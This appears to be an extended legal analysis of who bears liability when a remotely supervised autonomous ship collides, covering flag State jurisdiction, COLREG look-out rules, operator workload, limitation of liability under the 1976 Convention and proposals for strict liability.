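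Most scholars who have written on the question assume that the flag State has jurisdiction over a master ashore. A 1999 judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in the *Saiga* case gives them some support. The tribunal treated a ship, everything on it and "every person involved or interested in its operations" as a single entity linked to the flag State. Halog and Margat answer that the case concerned people and cargo physically connected with the ship. Even so, the majority view fits article 94 better, because a flag State could hardly ensure that a crewless ship is in the charge of a qualified master if it had no jurisdiction over the only person who could be that master.

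On either reading, Maltese officials could not inspect the Belgian centre, seize its logs or arrest the operator unless Belgium agreed. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a State may not exercise its power in another State's territory unless a rule permits it. When CMI surveyed 12 States in 2025, some saw no obstacle to an ROC abroad, while others mentioned conflicting laws and enforcement problems.

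Malta and Belgium could sign an agreement on access, or Malta could delegate its supervision to Belgium. IMO has also considered copying its system for safety management, in which another government or an authorised organisation can certify a company on the flag State's behalf. Halog and Margat reply that Belgium could withdraw its consent, and that a flag State which delegated everything would have only a nominal link to its ship. They conclude that, under present law, a flag State may not register a ship whose remote operations centre is abroad.

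That conclusion seems too strict, because Malta could still withdraw the ship's certificates and so stop it from trading. This is a powerful way to make a company cooperate, but it is much less useful for holding an individual to account after a collision.

Under article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag State or the person's own State may bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the master or anyone else in the ship's service after a collision on the high seas. In the example, that would be Malta or Poland, while the operator and most of the evidence are in Belgium. If Halog and Margat's reasoning also applied to article 97, which is in the same part of the convention, Belgium could prosecute as well, and the master ashore would lose a protection that a master on board has.

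### Look-out through cameras and microphones

Rule 5 of the COLREG requires a look-out "by sight and hearing". A person who watches a camera image and listens through a microphone is using both, and the rule does not specify where that person must be. The Belgian reply to CMI identifies no published Belgian case on the point and relies on the rule's purpose, which is to prevent collisions. On that reasoning, the test is whether the equipment is at least as good as a person on board.

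The answer can therefore change during a voyage. Salt spray on a lens or a two-second delay in the picture could give the operator a worse view than an officer on the bridge wing would have. Under the United Kingdom's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, a senior remote operator should promptly identify a sensor with unreliable output, foresee when the weather will degrade the sensors, and decide which sensors to prioritise when the connection is poor. The operator should also recognise when automated sensors are giving the watchkeeper "scanty information", a phrase from Rule 7 of the COLREG, which forbids assumptions based on such information.

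The problem is much harder with several ships. With ten to twelve cameras per ship, as at Seafar, six ships would produce 60 to 72 images, plus sound from each ship. Nobody can keep a look-out on all of that, so displays for fleet supervision hide most of it until an alert sounds. The operator therefore relies on software for the look-out and checks what it reports.

The Belgian reasoning could accept even this if the software proved as safe as a human look-out, but a court that gave more weight to the words "sight and hearing" might not. On the literal reading, a master of six ships would breach Rule 5 on five of them whenever the sixth needed close attention. A master on board has only one ship to watch, so the same rule would be harsher on the master ashore.

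### What a remote operator should know

In 2021, Soyer and colleagues found that the law did not cover the qualifications of control centre staff. They expected these staff to understand navigation as seafarers do, but to need less knowledge that is useful only on board and more knowledge of computers, communications and emergencies in the centre.

The British framework sets this out in detail. At management level, candidates mostly prove their competence through approved training, simulator work, practical training or an examination. They learn to coordinate and verify a voyage plan, write standing orders, manoeuvre a vessel with a poor connection and transfer control to a back-up centre. They also study the limits of autonomous systems and "legal accountability with regards to automation". They should recognise when an autonomous system exceeds safe limits and act to keep the vessel within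 them.

A claimant could use that last item against the operator of ship A, who intervened too late when the ship's software needed help. But the framework describes the safe navigation of "the vessel", in the singular. An equally competent operator could meet the standard when supervising one ship but fail it when supervising six.

The framework also covers assigning personnel and prioritizing tasks. This supports the case for holding the master responsible, because a person with authority over staffing can prevent the overload that leads to a missed alert. That authority helps little if only one person works the night shift. Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska describe a master on land who controls a small fleet with the help of one to three operators, but the operator in the six-ship example has no such help.

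### The moral crumple zone

The main objection comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the person nearest to it can instead protect the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the moral and legal blame, though that person may have had little control over what the system did.

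One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the reactor and took much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which years of automated flight had given them little practice. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the system's design made such mistakes more likely.

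The operator of ship A fits this description well. Other people made the decisions that left so little time to act, but the operator's name is the one in the log. Prosecutors have already charged people who supervised automation in other industries.

The Belgian lawyers who answered CMI's questionnaire shared the concern, warning against appointing a master for an autonomous ship "simply to have a scapegoat", because the law already offers enough ways to hold the owner or operating company liable. This is a good answer to those who want a master ashore mainly so that victims have somebody to sue. It does not settle the argument about safety, since a ship still needs a person with final authority, whoever pays the damages.

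Elish objects to blaming people for more than they could control, but this doesn't exempt people who supervise machines from answering for what they do. An operator who ignored ample warning, for example, is not a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

### Whether a master ashore can refuse an unsafe workload

Supporters of the traditional rule reply that a master controls the most important decision, whether to accept the job. A master on board can refuse to sail in a ship that is short of crew. Under SOLAS, nobody, including the owner, may prevent a master from taking a decision the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea. If a master ashore has the same authority, they can refuse to supervise a sixth ship, so they accept the risk if they agree to do it.

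Whether an employee ashore can answer like a master on board depends largely on employment law. According to Vio and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska, IMO's working group agreed that a remote master based ashore is not a seafarer in that role. Local employment and health and safety rules therefore apply instead of the Maritime Labour Convention, the 2006 treaty that protects seafarers and limits their working hours.

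In some respects, the employee ashore is better off. The Brussels Times' *Self-piloted cargo ship navigates for the first time in Wallonia* describes eight-hour shifts in an office-like setting, after which the operator can go home. British law also protects employees from dismissal for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent.

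The requirement that danger be "imminent" makes it hard for an operator to refuse in time. At the start of a quiet shift, six ships on open water may look manageable, and a manager could fairly call a refusal premature. The danger becomes imminent when one ship's engine fails and another changes course, and by then it is too late for a refusal to help. The operator may also lack the information to object earlier, because the company and the software maker know more about how often alerts coincide.

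A master ashore is also easier to replace. A company that wants to overrule a master in mid-ocean has to argue by radio with someone who will probably remain in command until the next port, whereas a manager in an office can replace a remote master with a colleague within minutes. With eight-hour shifts, each ship has three masters a day, so if one refuses, the same six ships may pass to another. The shifts also weaken the claim that a remote master gives the ship one identifiable person in charge, since a ten-day voyage would involve about thirty periods of command.

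A company could give the master a real right to refuse by setting a maximum number of ships for each type of water and letting the master hand any ship to a colleague, or put it into its fallback state, without asking a manager. It could also keep a record of refusals that the flag State can inspect. A master who had those powers and still kept all six ships could fairly be treated like a master on board.

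## The view that the company running the ships should answer

A master ashore can refuse a sixth ship only if the company gives the master that power. This is one reason to put liability on the company instead. In the six-ship example, the company chose the navigation software, assigned all six ships to one person and wrote the roster that left nobody free to help with ship B.

The company also keeps the savings from having one operator supervise several ships. *Pushing the limits* (Carey, 2024) repeats an estimate from an industry seminar that an ROC needs at least 18 staff to keep two or three people on watch around the clock, and must serve more than one ship to cover its costs. An operator on a salary gains nothing from supervising additional ships. The company or its insurers can also pay damages, which an operator rarely can.

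### Two ways to hold the company liable

The first route is vicarious liability for the operator's fault. If the operator silenced ship A's alert without reading it, the company is liable however well it trained its staff. But if the operator behaved reasonably, the company is not liable on this basis.

The second route is the company's own fault. A company can be careless in how many ships it assigns to each person, how it trains operators, which displays and alert settings it chooses, and how it manages safety. It may have been negligent to leave one operator alone with six ships, for example, even if that operator did everything a competent person could. Criminal courts have followed similar reasoning, as when a Swiss court convicted managers of an air traffic control company after the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen.

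A claimant can measure the company's conduct against IMO's MASS Code. Shipping companies already need a safety management system, a set of written procedures for running their ships safely. Under the MASS Code, this system should also cover any remote operations centre involved. When drawing it up, the company should consider what it expects of the centre, the stress on the people who work there, and emergencies that involve several locations. A company with no procedure for two ships needing the same operator would find it hard to argue that it had considered these things.

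The claimant must still prove that the company's carelessness caused the collision, and showing that the operator was supervising six ships may not be enough. If the operator had been watching only ships A and B, the same two events would have led to the same result. The better argument is that the company had nobody on call to take over one of the ships.

The number of ships matters more to what the company should have foreseen. Suppose one operator supervises six ships, and each needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. When ship A raises an alert, the chance that at least one of the other five is already occupying the operator is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With only one other ship, it would be 5%. A company can calculate this chance from its own alert records before it assigns the ships, but the operator usually cannot.

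Those records may not last, because the Code's minimum storage period for logged data, which should cover remote operations and automated decisions, is only 30 days. The Code gives the Administration and accident investigators the right to ask for the data, but not the other ship's owner. The owner's lawyers would therefore be wise to demand in the first week that the company preserve everything.

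### Whose mistakes the company answers for

According to Comité Maritime International, shipowners are often liable for others who provide services to the ship, as well as for employees, usually if the owner has some insight into the work or control over it. It is harder to hold the owner liable for work that is further from the operation of the ship.

A remote operator is at the near end of that scale, whether or not the operator is called the master. The Comité Maritime International says that letting owners escape liability by contracting out the control of their ships would be "a major alteration of existing maritime law".

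Liability is harder to assign when communications fail. Suppose a fault in a satellite network delays ship A's alert by three minutes. The operator has done nothing wrong, and the owner may not have been able to foresee the failure or even choose the network. Making the owner bear this risk too would be simpler, but the Comité Maritime International finds that difficult to justify where liability depends on fault. An owner's liability for remote operators may therefore be narrower than its liability for a crew on board.

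That reasoning applies better to a rare outage than to an ordinary one. Links at sea fail often enough for a company to plan for it, and under the MASS Code its emergency plans should consider how to maintain a minimum level of connectivity. A company whose plan let ship A continue through traffic at 15 knots with no working link could be at fault for that plan, even though the outage was not its fault.

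Software developers, equipment manufacturers and shipyards are crucial to the ship's safety, but their influence on a given voyage is indirect, so the owner does not normally answer for their mistakes. A claimant has to pursue them under general law, which means identifying the right firm, finding the error and proving that it caused the collision. If the error is in code written years earlier, the time limit for a claim may already have expired. Comité Maritime International points out that blaming these firms could leave the shipowner, who uses the technology and profits from it, with no liability.

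### When a contractor runs the ROC

Suppose now that ships A and B belong to different companies, which have both hired the same contractor to supervise their ships.

The MASS Code lets a contractor that runs one or more ROCs, called a "remote operation management company", set up its own safety management system for them if the Administration is satisfied with it. The contractor then needs a document of compliance for itself and a management certificate for each ROC. Its system supplements, but does not replace, the one that each ship's company maintains. The ship's company should still ensure that its own system works at the ROC, and should document who is responsible for which tasks. The ship's company therefore keeps safety duties after outsourcing the watch, but the Code does not settle who pays for a collision.

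If the Comité Maritime International is right, ship A's owner is still liable for negligent navigation by the contractor's operator. Claimants in some countries may have to argue for this in court. In England, for example, a business is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so the crewed ship's owner would have to show that navigating a ship is an exception.

The position is clearer for cargo on board ship A. The Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many contracts for carrying goods by sea, require the carrier to exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before the voyage begins. In *The Muncaster Castle* (1961), the House of Lords held that a carrier remains liable if it delegates this work to a contractor who does it carelessly. Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, concludes that an outside ROC provider would count as the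 carrier's agent or servant. Its operators would count as crew, and a seaworthy ship needs a competent crew of sufficient size. On that view, ship A could be unseaworthy before it leaves port because too few operators are on watch at the ROC.

The crewed ship's owner has no contract with the carrier and cannot rely on these rules. But the rules weaken the argument that staffing at the ROC is solely the contractor's responsibility.

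Sharing an ROC also creates a conflict of interest. Buğra (2019), in *Insuring Remotely Operated Vessels*, notes that a conventional master has to reconcile competing interests on one ship, while a remote operator may have to choose between ships. In the example, the operator who stays with ship B protects one customer to the detriment of another. Ship A's owner could have asked in advance how many other ships the operator would watch and which ship would take priority. An owner that bought the cheapest service without asking may itself be at fault, whether or not it is also liable for the contractor.

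### How contracts and insurance move the loss

The owner and the contractor can agree how to divide the loss between themselves. Their agreement does not reduce what the crewed ship's owner can claim, but it affects how much each of them ends up paying.

BIMCO, an international shipping association, publishes a standard management agreement for autonomous ships called AUTOSHIPMAN. Carey quotes its liability clause, which favours the manager. The manager owes the owner nothing unless the loss resulted "solely" from negligence or worse by the manager, its employees or its subcontractors. Even then, the manager pays at most ten times its annual fee, unless it caused the loss intentionally or recklessly. If the fee is 300,000 dollars, an owner that paid 4 million after a collision with a crewed ship can recover at most 3 million from the manager. If the crewed ship was partly to blame, the owner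 might recover nothing, because the loss might not count as resulting "solely" from the manager's negligence.

A second part of the clause frees the manager from liability for the crew's negligence, and the agreement defines "crew" to include ROC operators. This protection doesn't apply if the manager failed in certain of its own duties in managing the crew and the ROC. Carey thinks the two parts can be reconciled if an operator's error in navigation falls under the second. An owner would then recover more easily for poor staffing than for a navigation error, so it would have a reason to prove that the manager overloaded the operator.

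Insurance for damage to ship A itself raises a similar problem of definition. A standard hull policy covers loss caused by the negligence of the "master, officers and crew". Buğra doubts that these words always cover remote operators, especially if they work for an independent contractor, and recommends a separate clause for them. One policy Buğra cites defines crew to include anyone engaged in "direct control and operation" of the vessel from a remote location. Even this definition might not cover the operator in the example, who was supervising ship A but had not yet taken control of it.

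If the connection fails and the operator cannot see what is happening, the operator may not have been negligent. The negligence clause then does not apply, and the owner may have no cover for the damage unless the policy lists loss of connection as a separate risk.

The equipment ashore needs insurance too. The British Marine Insurance Act 1906 treats the fittings that a ship ordinarily needs for a special trade as part of the ship, but only if the insured party owns them. An owner who hires an ROC does not own its screens and servers, so they do not count as part of the ship. Some drone policies cover the ground station by naming it as part of the insured aircraft, and a shipping policy could do the same. A bigger worry for liability insurers is that a fire, power cut or cyberattack at one ROC could cause accidents on every ship it supervises.

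### Who may limit liability

Shipowners can cap their liability so that they can buy insurance at a reasonable price. The British judge Lord Denning conceded that there was little justice in the rule but found "its justification in convenience". Under the 1976 Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims, the cap is available to a ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator, and to anyone for whose act, neglect or default the shipowner is responsible. A remote operator employed by the owner falls into the last group. According to Carey, software suppliers do not, because they have no control of the ship and the shipowner is not responsible for them.

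Whether an ROC contractor may limit its liability depends largely on what "operator" means. Limitation treaties had used the word for more than 60 years before any court ruled on its meaning, according to *Splitt Chartering APS v Saga Shipholding Norway AS (The “Stema Barge II”)* (2021), a note from Quadrant Chambers, where the barrister who won the case practises.

The *Stema Barge II* was an unmanned barge loaded with rock for repairs to a railway near Dover. In November 2016 it dragged its anchor in a storm and, according to the claim, damaged an undersea cable carrying electricity from France to England. Three companies from one group were involved. The Court of Appeal's *Splitt Chartering APS & Ors. v Stema Shipping (UK) Limited* (2021) records that the registered owner had no employees and that the Danish charterer's staff ran the barge. The third company, Stema UK, was buying the rock.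 Its staff anchored the barge, maintained its generators and lights, watched the weather and advised on whether to leave it there.

The cable's owner accepted that the first two companies could limit their liability to about 5.5 million pounds, but disputed that Stema UK could. The trial judge held that Stema UK was an operator because it had put its employees on board to work the barge. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that an operator must have some management or control of the vessel and that working its machinery is not enough. Lord Justice Phillips saw no reason to treat an unmanned vessel differently.

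A contractor that takes full charge of ship A would probably meet this test, while one that only supplies people to watch screens under the owner's instructions probably would not. Carey expects ROC providers will often fall outside the definition and could face unlimited liability for several ships at once. Claimants would then have good reason to sue the contractor instead of the owner.

If the shipowner is responsible for the contractor's operator, as the Comité Maritime International expects, the contractor can also use the cap as a person for whom the shipowner answers. Stema UK raised this argument and then withdrew it, so the court did not decide it. A claimant who wants the full amount from the contractor would have to argue that the shipowner is not responsible for the contractor, and so risk giving up the vicarious claim against the owner. The countries that negotiated the convention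 rejected a proposal to stop owners from extending the cap to others by contract, so an owner and a contractor may be able to secure the cap for the contractor by agreeing that the owner is responsible for it.

Carey would prefer to amend the convention so that it plainly covers ROCs, arguing that a limited claim that an insurer will pay is worth more than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt contractor.

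### Why the cap is almost unbreakable

Under the convention before the 1976 one, shipowners lost the cap if the accident involved their "actual fault or privity", and they had to prove that it did not. *The Lady Gwendolen* was decided in 1965 under similar British legislation. The master of a ship owned by the brewer Guinness was paying no attention to the radar when he hit an anchored vessel in thick fog on the River Mersey. Guinness had never trained him to use the radar or pointed out the official notice about using it in fog. The court held that this was the company's own fault and refused to limit its liability.

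The case resembles a claim that a company overloaded its remote operator, but the result today would almost certainly be different. To break the cap on liability under article 4 of the 1976 Convention, the claimant has to prove that the loss resulted from the shipowner's personal act or omission, and that the shipowner either intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably result. In *The Leerort* (2001), the English Court of Appeal took this to require that the shipowner foresaw the very loss that occurred. A Canadian fisherman who deliberately cut an undersea cable twice was still allowed to limit his liability.

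Carey counts only two cases in which claimants successfully relied on article 4. In one, the skipper and owner of a fishing boat steered against the traffic in the Dover Strait to reach the fishing grounds first. In the other, the man behind the owning company had his ship sunk on purpose.

An IMO resolution of December 2021 describes the test as "virtually unbreakable". It sets the necessary level of blame above gross negligence and treats the conduct of the master, crew and servants as irrelevant. Even serious mistakes by the operator would therefore leave the cap in place. A board that approved six ships per operator against its safety manager's warning might have been reckless, but the claimant would also need to prove that the directors knew a collision would probably follow, not just that one might.

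Breaking the cap may also gain the claimant little. Under the same resolution, an owner loses the cap only for conduct that would also deprive it of insurance cover. The claimant could win the right to the full amount from a company with one damaged ship and no insurance.

### The cap for a ship of 5,000 tons

The convention sets its limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The current figures come from amendments to a 1996 protocol and have applied since June 2015, according to IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)*. For property damage, the limit is 1.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 2,000 gross tonnage, plus 604 SDR for each further ton up to 30,000. If ship A measures 5,000 gross tonnage, the sum is:

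1,510,000 + (3,000 × 604) = 3,322,000 SDR

At an assumed rate of 1.40 dollars to the SDR, this is about 4.65 million dollars. Ship A's owner owed 6 million in the earlier example, so the crewed ship's owner would be 1.35 million short. Claims for death and injury have a separate limit at twice these rates, about 9.3 million dollars. The amount a victim can recover therefore depends partly on the size of the ship that did the damage. If ship A had a gross tonnage of 20,000, its property limit would be about 17.3 million dollars and the crewed ship's owner would receive the full 6 million.

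The liability limit also depends on the country. The *Wakashio*, a Japanese-owned bulk carrier, ran aground off Mauritius in 2020. Mauritius had joined only the original 1976 Convention, under which the limit was 13 million SDR. In Japan, which applies the later protocol, it would have been 46.5 million.

The cap weakens the argument that liability gives a company reason to employ enough operators. Suppose keeping one more operator on watch around the clock takes six employees and costs 600,000 dollars a year, and would prevent one collision every ten years that does 10 million dollars of damage to others. The extra operator would then prevent an average of 1 million dollars of damage a year. But a company that never has to pay more than 4.65 million dollars per collision would save only 465,000 dollars a year in compensation, so liability to others would not be enough on its own to justify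 the expense. The company might still have reason to add the operator if it also counted damage to its own ship, or if its insurer charged more for a high ratio of ships to operators.

### When one mistake affects two ships

The cap applies to all claims that arise on one "distinct occasion". In *The Schwan* (1892), a ship hit two others within a short time, and the English Court of Appeal asked whether both collisions came from the same act of bad seamanship. They came from two different mistakes, so the owner was liable up to the full limit for each. The owner must prove that there was only one occasion.

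This matters when a person ashore takes over after an accident has begun. Suppose ship A hits the crewed ship, and the operator then overrides the software, reverses without looking and hits a third vessel. A court could well treat the reversing as a second occasion with a new limit. In a 2010 Australian case, a container ship fouled a gas pipeline with its anchor and went astern six minutes later, which damaged the pipe further. The court found that the incident involved two distinct occasions.

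A single mistake at an ROC can also affect two ships at once, which the drafters of the 1976 Convention did not have in mind. Suppose a faulty update at the ROC sends ships C and D off course in the same minute, and each damages another vessel. One cause has led to two accidents, and the convention calculates the limit from a ship's tonnage. Carey concludes that each accident would logically count as a distinct occasion, with its own limit and its own fund.

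Two funds can leave a victim with less than one combined fund would. Suppose ship C measures 5,000 gross tonnage and causes 10 million dollars of damage, while ship D measures 20,000 and causes 1 million. Ship C's victim receives 4.65 million and ship D's receives the full 1 million. The unused 16.3 million of ship D's limit is not available to ship C's victim, who would have been paid in full from a combined fund. Carey raises the possibility of combining the tonnage of both ships, or even of the ROC's whole fleet, in serious cases. This would make sense if one company ran all the ships, but it would be hard on an owner whose ship had no part in the accident and only shared an ROC with one that did.

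### How much an owner can be expected to know

If the software is at fault, a court could try to hold the owner liable by raising the standard of care. The owner has overall responsibility for the ship's safety, so it should choose its suppliers carefully, test what they deliver and train its people to use it. If the software fails, the court could treat this as a sign that the owner had not tested it enough.

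The Comité Maritime International finds that this approach would not fit the law of many countries. Testing and verifying navigation technology is far from a shipowner's core business, and a very high duty to do so would require knowledge and control that owners lack. An accident also does not prove that the technology was defective. Carey makes a similar point about cargo claims, citing the argument that nobody can reasonably expect a carrier to verify every line of code, and that no human may be able to follow a system that uses machine learning.

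This is a good objection to making owners answer for hidden software defects, but it does not apply to staffing. The company decides how many people are on watch, subject to the flag State's minimum, and does not need access to the code to do so. According to the same passage by Comité Maritime International, owners are not normally negligent in law if they had no "realistic alternative course of action". A company that leaves one person alone with six ships could nearly always have paid for a second person or supervised fewer ships. Where a contractor runs the ROC, the owner can write the limit on ships per operator into the contract.

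An ordinary company can also do some testing itself. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should take part in validating the systems in realistic scenarios. A company could simulate an engine fault on one ship and a dangerous change of course on another, and time how long the operator takes to notice the second. If the operator regularly needs five minutes and the alert allows four, the company can tell without reading any code that the alert gives the operator too little time.

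The harder case is one where the company ran this test and put a second operator on watch, but a collision still happened because the software turned ship A too late for anyone to correct it. Neither the operators nor the company was at fault, so the crewed ship's owner would have no claim against them on either ground.

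## The view that liability should not depend on anyone's fault

Even if everyone on ship A's side was careful, its software could turn it into the crewed ship's path too late for anyone to correct the turn. If liability depends on human fault, the crewed ship's owner then bears the whole 10 million dollars of damage to its ship.

The crewed ship's owner does even worse if its officers made a small mistake. If they were slow to turn to starboard and nobody on ship A's side was negligent, the crewed ship is the only one at fault under the 1910 Collision Convention. Before any cap on liability, its owner would bear its own loss of 10 million and owe ship A's owner 6 million, even though the software was the main cause of the collision.

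Collisions without fault also happen between conventional ships, but the Comité Maritime International expects more of them as ships become autonomous. Its starting principle is that victims should be no worse off than after a similar accident with a conventional ship. If an officer on ship A's bridge had made the same turn, a court would probably have found negligence and the owner would have paid. There seems to be no good reason for the victim to lose that claim because the owner replaced the officer with software.

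One proposal would make the shipowner pay without proof of fault, and another would make the software's maker pay under product liability law. A country could adopt both.

### Where shipowners already have strict liability

Strict liability in maritime law covers passenger claims as well as pollution, as Carey (2023) notes in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*.

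The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's registered owner pay for oil pollution damage even if nobody was careless. The only exceptions are narrow ones for war, exceptional natural disasters, deliberate damage by a third party and a government's failure to maintain navigational aids. Owners of larger tankers must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The convention also bars pollution claims against the crew, pilots and several others so that claims go to one insured party, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. The Nairobi Convention of 2007 similarly makes the registered owner pay to locate, mark and remove a hazardous wreck.

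These treaties apply however the ship was navigated. If ship A were a tanker and spilled oil after the collision, fishermen on the nearest coast could claim against its owner without proving fault, but the owner of the ship it hit would have to prove fault.

The reason for the difference is that the fishermen did nothing to create the risk, while two ships that meet at sea both contribute to it, and it is sensible to divide a loss between them by fault. But that reasoning holds only if a bad decision on either ship counts as somebody's fault, and on ship A it may not.

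New strict liability treaties take a long time to enter into force. IMO adopted a convention on hazardous and noxious cargoes in 1996 and revised it in 2010. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified it together on 14 April 2026, bringing the total to the required 12 States, according to LISCR (2026), the company that runs the Liberian ship registry. *Najważniejsze postanowienia 113 sesji Komitetu Prawnego (IMO LEG)* (2026), from the Polish classification society Polski Rejestr Statków, gives 30 November 2027 as the earliest date for entry into force, provided the member States' cargo volumes are large enough. If a treaty on autonomous ships were adopted in 2026 and took as long, it would enter into force in 2057.

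### Options short of strict liability

The Comité Maritime International sets out a range of options for reform without recommending one. The easiest is to do nothing and leave the problem to national courts. Some courts would treat a software error like any other technical failure of the ship. Others would look for a negligent person, find none and leave each side to bear its own loss.

A court could also find fault without blaming any one person, by treating several small lapses on the owner's side as negligence when taken together. This would help a claimant if ship A's company had set its alerts slightly late, rushed a handover and postponed an update, but not if the company had been careful throughout.

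The law could also presume fault and make the owner prove that its side took care. This would help a claimant who cannot obtain the ship's data, but a careful owner could still rebut the presumption. In a variation, the owner pays unless it can show that someone for whom it is not responsible caused the accident. Ship A's owner would then blame the software maker, and the crewed ship's owner would have to bring a new claim against that company.

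A more promising option makes the owner liable if the ship was defective, meaning less safe than the maritime world could reasonably expect. The idea comes from product liability law. Comité Maritime International describes a duty that could continue throughout the ship's life. A ship that was safe five years ago may be defective today if its owner has not installed updates.

Full strict liability goes further by making the owner pay for the collision whether or not the ship was defective, subject to a list of exceptions. One justification is that the owner took a calculated risk with new technology and keeps the profits. Another is that the owner is best placed to prevent accidents. The Comité Maritime International considers this the cleanest legal solution and the one that demands the most political effort.

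The defect test fits collisions better. A court can judge how the ship manoeuvred from its track, speed and turns, without having to find a person at fault. If a competent officer would not have made ship A's turn, the ship was defective and its owner pays. If ship A manoeuvred as well as anyone could expect and still collided, its owner is in the same position as the owner of a well-handled conventional ship.

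### Whether a ship can be at fault

Some countries may not need a new law to impose liability without fault on anyone's part. The 1910 Convention refers to the fault "of the vessel" and does not specify that a person must have been careless. In legal systems derived from the Napoleonic Code, an object can be "at fault", and its owner may be liable for a defect nobody could have known about. According to Comité Maritime International, some jurisdictions treat a ship's hidden defects as faults of the vessel under the 1910 Convention.

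CMI has also described the law quite differently. According to its *Questionnaire on the Collision Conventions*, the convention does not make an owner liable for a defect that the owner could not have detected with due diligence. Each description is probably accurate for some countries. Ship A's owner could therefore owe millions in one court and nothing in another for the same collision, and the crewed ship's owner would have good reason to seek ship A's arrest in a country whose courts would hold ship A's owner liable.

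CMI (2025) reports a small group of maritime lawyers' discussions of how the convention would apply to autonomous ships. They thought it could cope with such ships if courts accept that things can be at fault. They also saw no reason not to apply its equal-sharing rule to an unidentified programming error. Under that rule, if the crewed ship lost 10 million and ship A lost 6 million, ship A's owner would owe 5 million and the crewed ship's owner 3 million, so ship A's owner would pay a net 2 million.

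That rule is of limited use because it applies only if both ships were at fault. It does not make a programming error count as a fault, so a court that requires human negligence would never apply it.

CMI is preparing a protocol that could settle the matter. In November 2025, the leaders of its working group reported that they would propose amendments on both the fault of a colliding vessel and strict liability for its defects. They had dropped the more controversial ideas, including channelling, compulsory insurance and changes to liability towards people and cargo on board. States could join the protocol without leaving the 1910 Convention.

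A rule on defects need not single out autonomous ships, because a hidden flaw in a conventional ship's steering gear could have the same consequences as one in ship A's software. However, "defect" is hard to define. A rudder that jams is plainly defective, but software that runs as written and sets a bad course may not be, unless the definition covers poor decisions as well as malfunctions.

The working group hoped to present a draft in Rio de Janeiro in May 2026. CMI (2026) lists vessel liability among the subjects discussed there, but mentions no agreed text. Any draft would then go to the national maritime law associations and CMI's assembly before States could consider it.

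### Objections to strict liability for shipowners

The legal objection is serious for countries that have joined the 1910 Convention. The Comité Maritime International suggested in 2024 that presuming fault might be compatible with the convention, but the lawyers in its 2025 discussions concluded that a national law presuming an autonomous ship to be at fault would violate article 6, which abolished legal presumptions. Strict liability would also conflict with the convention, even if the other ship's negligence reduced the payment. A court may still infer fault from the facts of a particular case, for example because the ship did something very strange.

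The later view is more convincing because article 6 rules out a presumption against every autonomous ship. But the convention covers only damage to the colliding ships and to the people and goods on board. If ship A hit a bridge or a wind turbine instead, national law would apply, and a country could make the ship's owner strictly liable without waiting for a protocol.

The fairness objection is harder to answer. If two ships behave identically, it seems wrong for one owner to pay merely because software was steering that ship. Comité Maritime International gives the example of an autonomous ship that correctly holds its course and speed until a crewed ship suddenly turns in front of it. Reducing the crewed ship's compensation to reflect its own negligence would probably resolve that case. But that would not help if both ships behaved properly, and the autonomous ship's owner would pay for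 an accident that might have happened anyway.

Strict liability also gives odd results when two autonomous ships collide. If each owner must pay for the other's damage, two owners who lost 10 million and 6 million dollars take on each other's losses. The law would still need a way to compare the two ships' behaviour, which brings back something very like fault.

The rule would also need to specify when it applies, because the same ship may switch in and out of autonomous operation several times on a voyage. If strict liability applied only while software was in control, an owner would have a reason to conceal that it was. Worse, an operator who overrode ship A's software a minute before impact might end strict liability at that moment, and the dispute would then be about whether the operator steered badly in the last minute. A sensible rule would depend on who or what was in control when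 the danger arose.

Some lawyers in the CMI discussions worried that liability without fault would punish owners who invest in modern technology, perhaps for lack of seafarers. This objection is weaker if the technology is as safe as its sellers claim, because owners with few collisions would have little to pay.

The same applies to the cost of insurance. Strict liability moves the cost of the damage from the crewed ship's hull insurer to ship A's liability insurer, without adding to the damage. Suppose a collision of this kind happens once in 1,000 years of operating a ship and does 10 million dollars of damage. The average cost is 10,000 dollars per ship per year, or 4,650 dollars if the owner can cap its payment at the 4.65 million calculated earlier for a ship of 5,000 tons. Either sum is small compared with the 600,000 dollars a year assumed earlier for one extra operator on watch around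 the clock.

Nobody yet knows how often remotely supervised ships will collide, and insurers charge more when a risk is uncertain. They would also worry that one faulty update could reach hundreds of ships in a week. But if an insurer with access to the safety data will not cover the risk at a tolerable price, that is a poor reason to leave the risk with the owners of other ships.

### What IMO has decided

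IMO's Legal Committee is the obvious place to negotiate a common rule, and Birch Reynardson, in *CMI on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships at LEG111*, called it "ideally placed" to deal with liability. But the committee has moved slowly. It finished reviewing its own treaties for autonomous ships in July 2021, according to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*. The review left out ordinary collision damage because no IMO treaty covers it. When Comité Maritime International submitted its research in 2024, its representative warned that countries might adopt their own rules if the committee did not act.

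At its meetings in March 2025 and April 2026, IMO's Legal Committee did not decide who should pay after a collision. At the first, it approved the joint working group's last report and agreed to revise its road map to match the MASS Code's timetable, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025). At the second, it adopted the revised road map with minor changes. It also rejected a proposal for a working group at its next session because it considered this premature while the Code was unfinished, LISCR reports.

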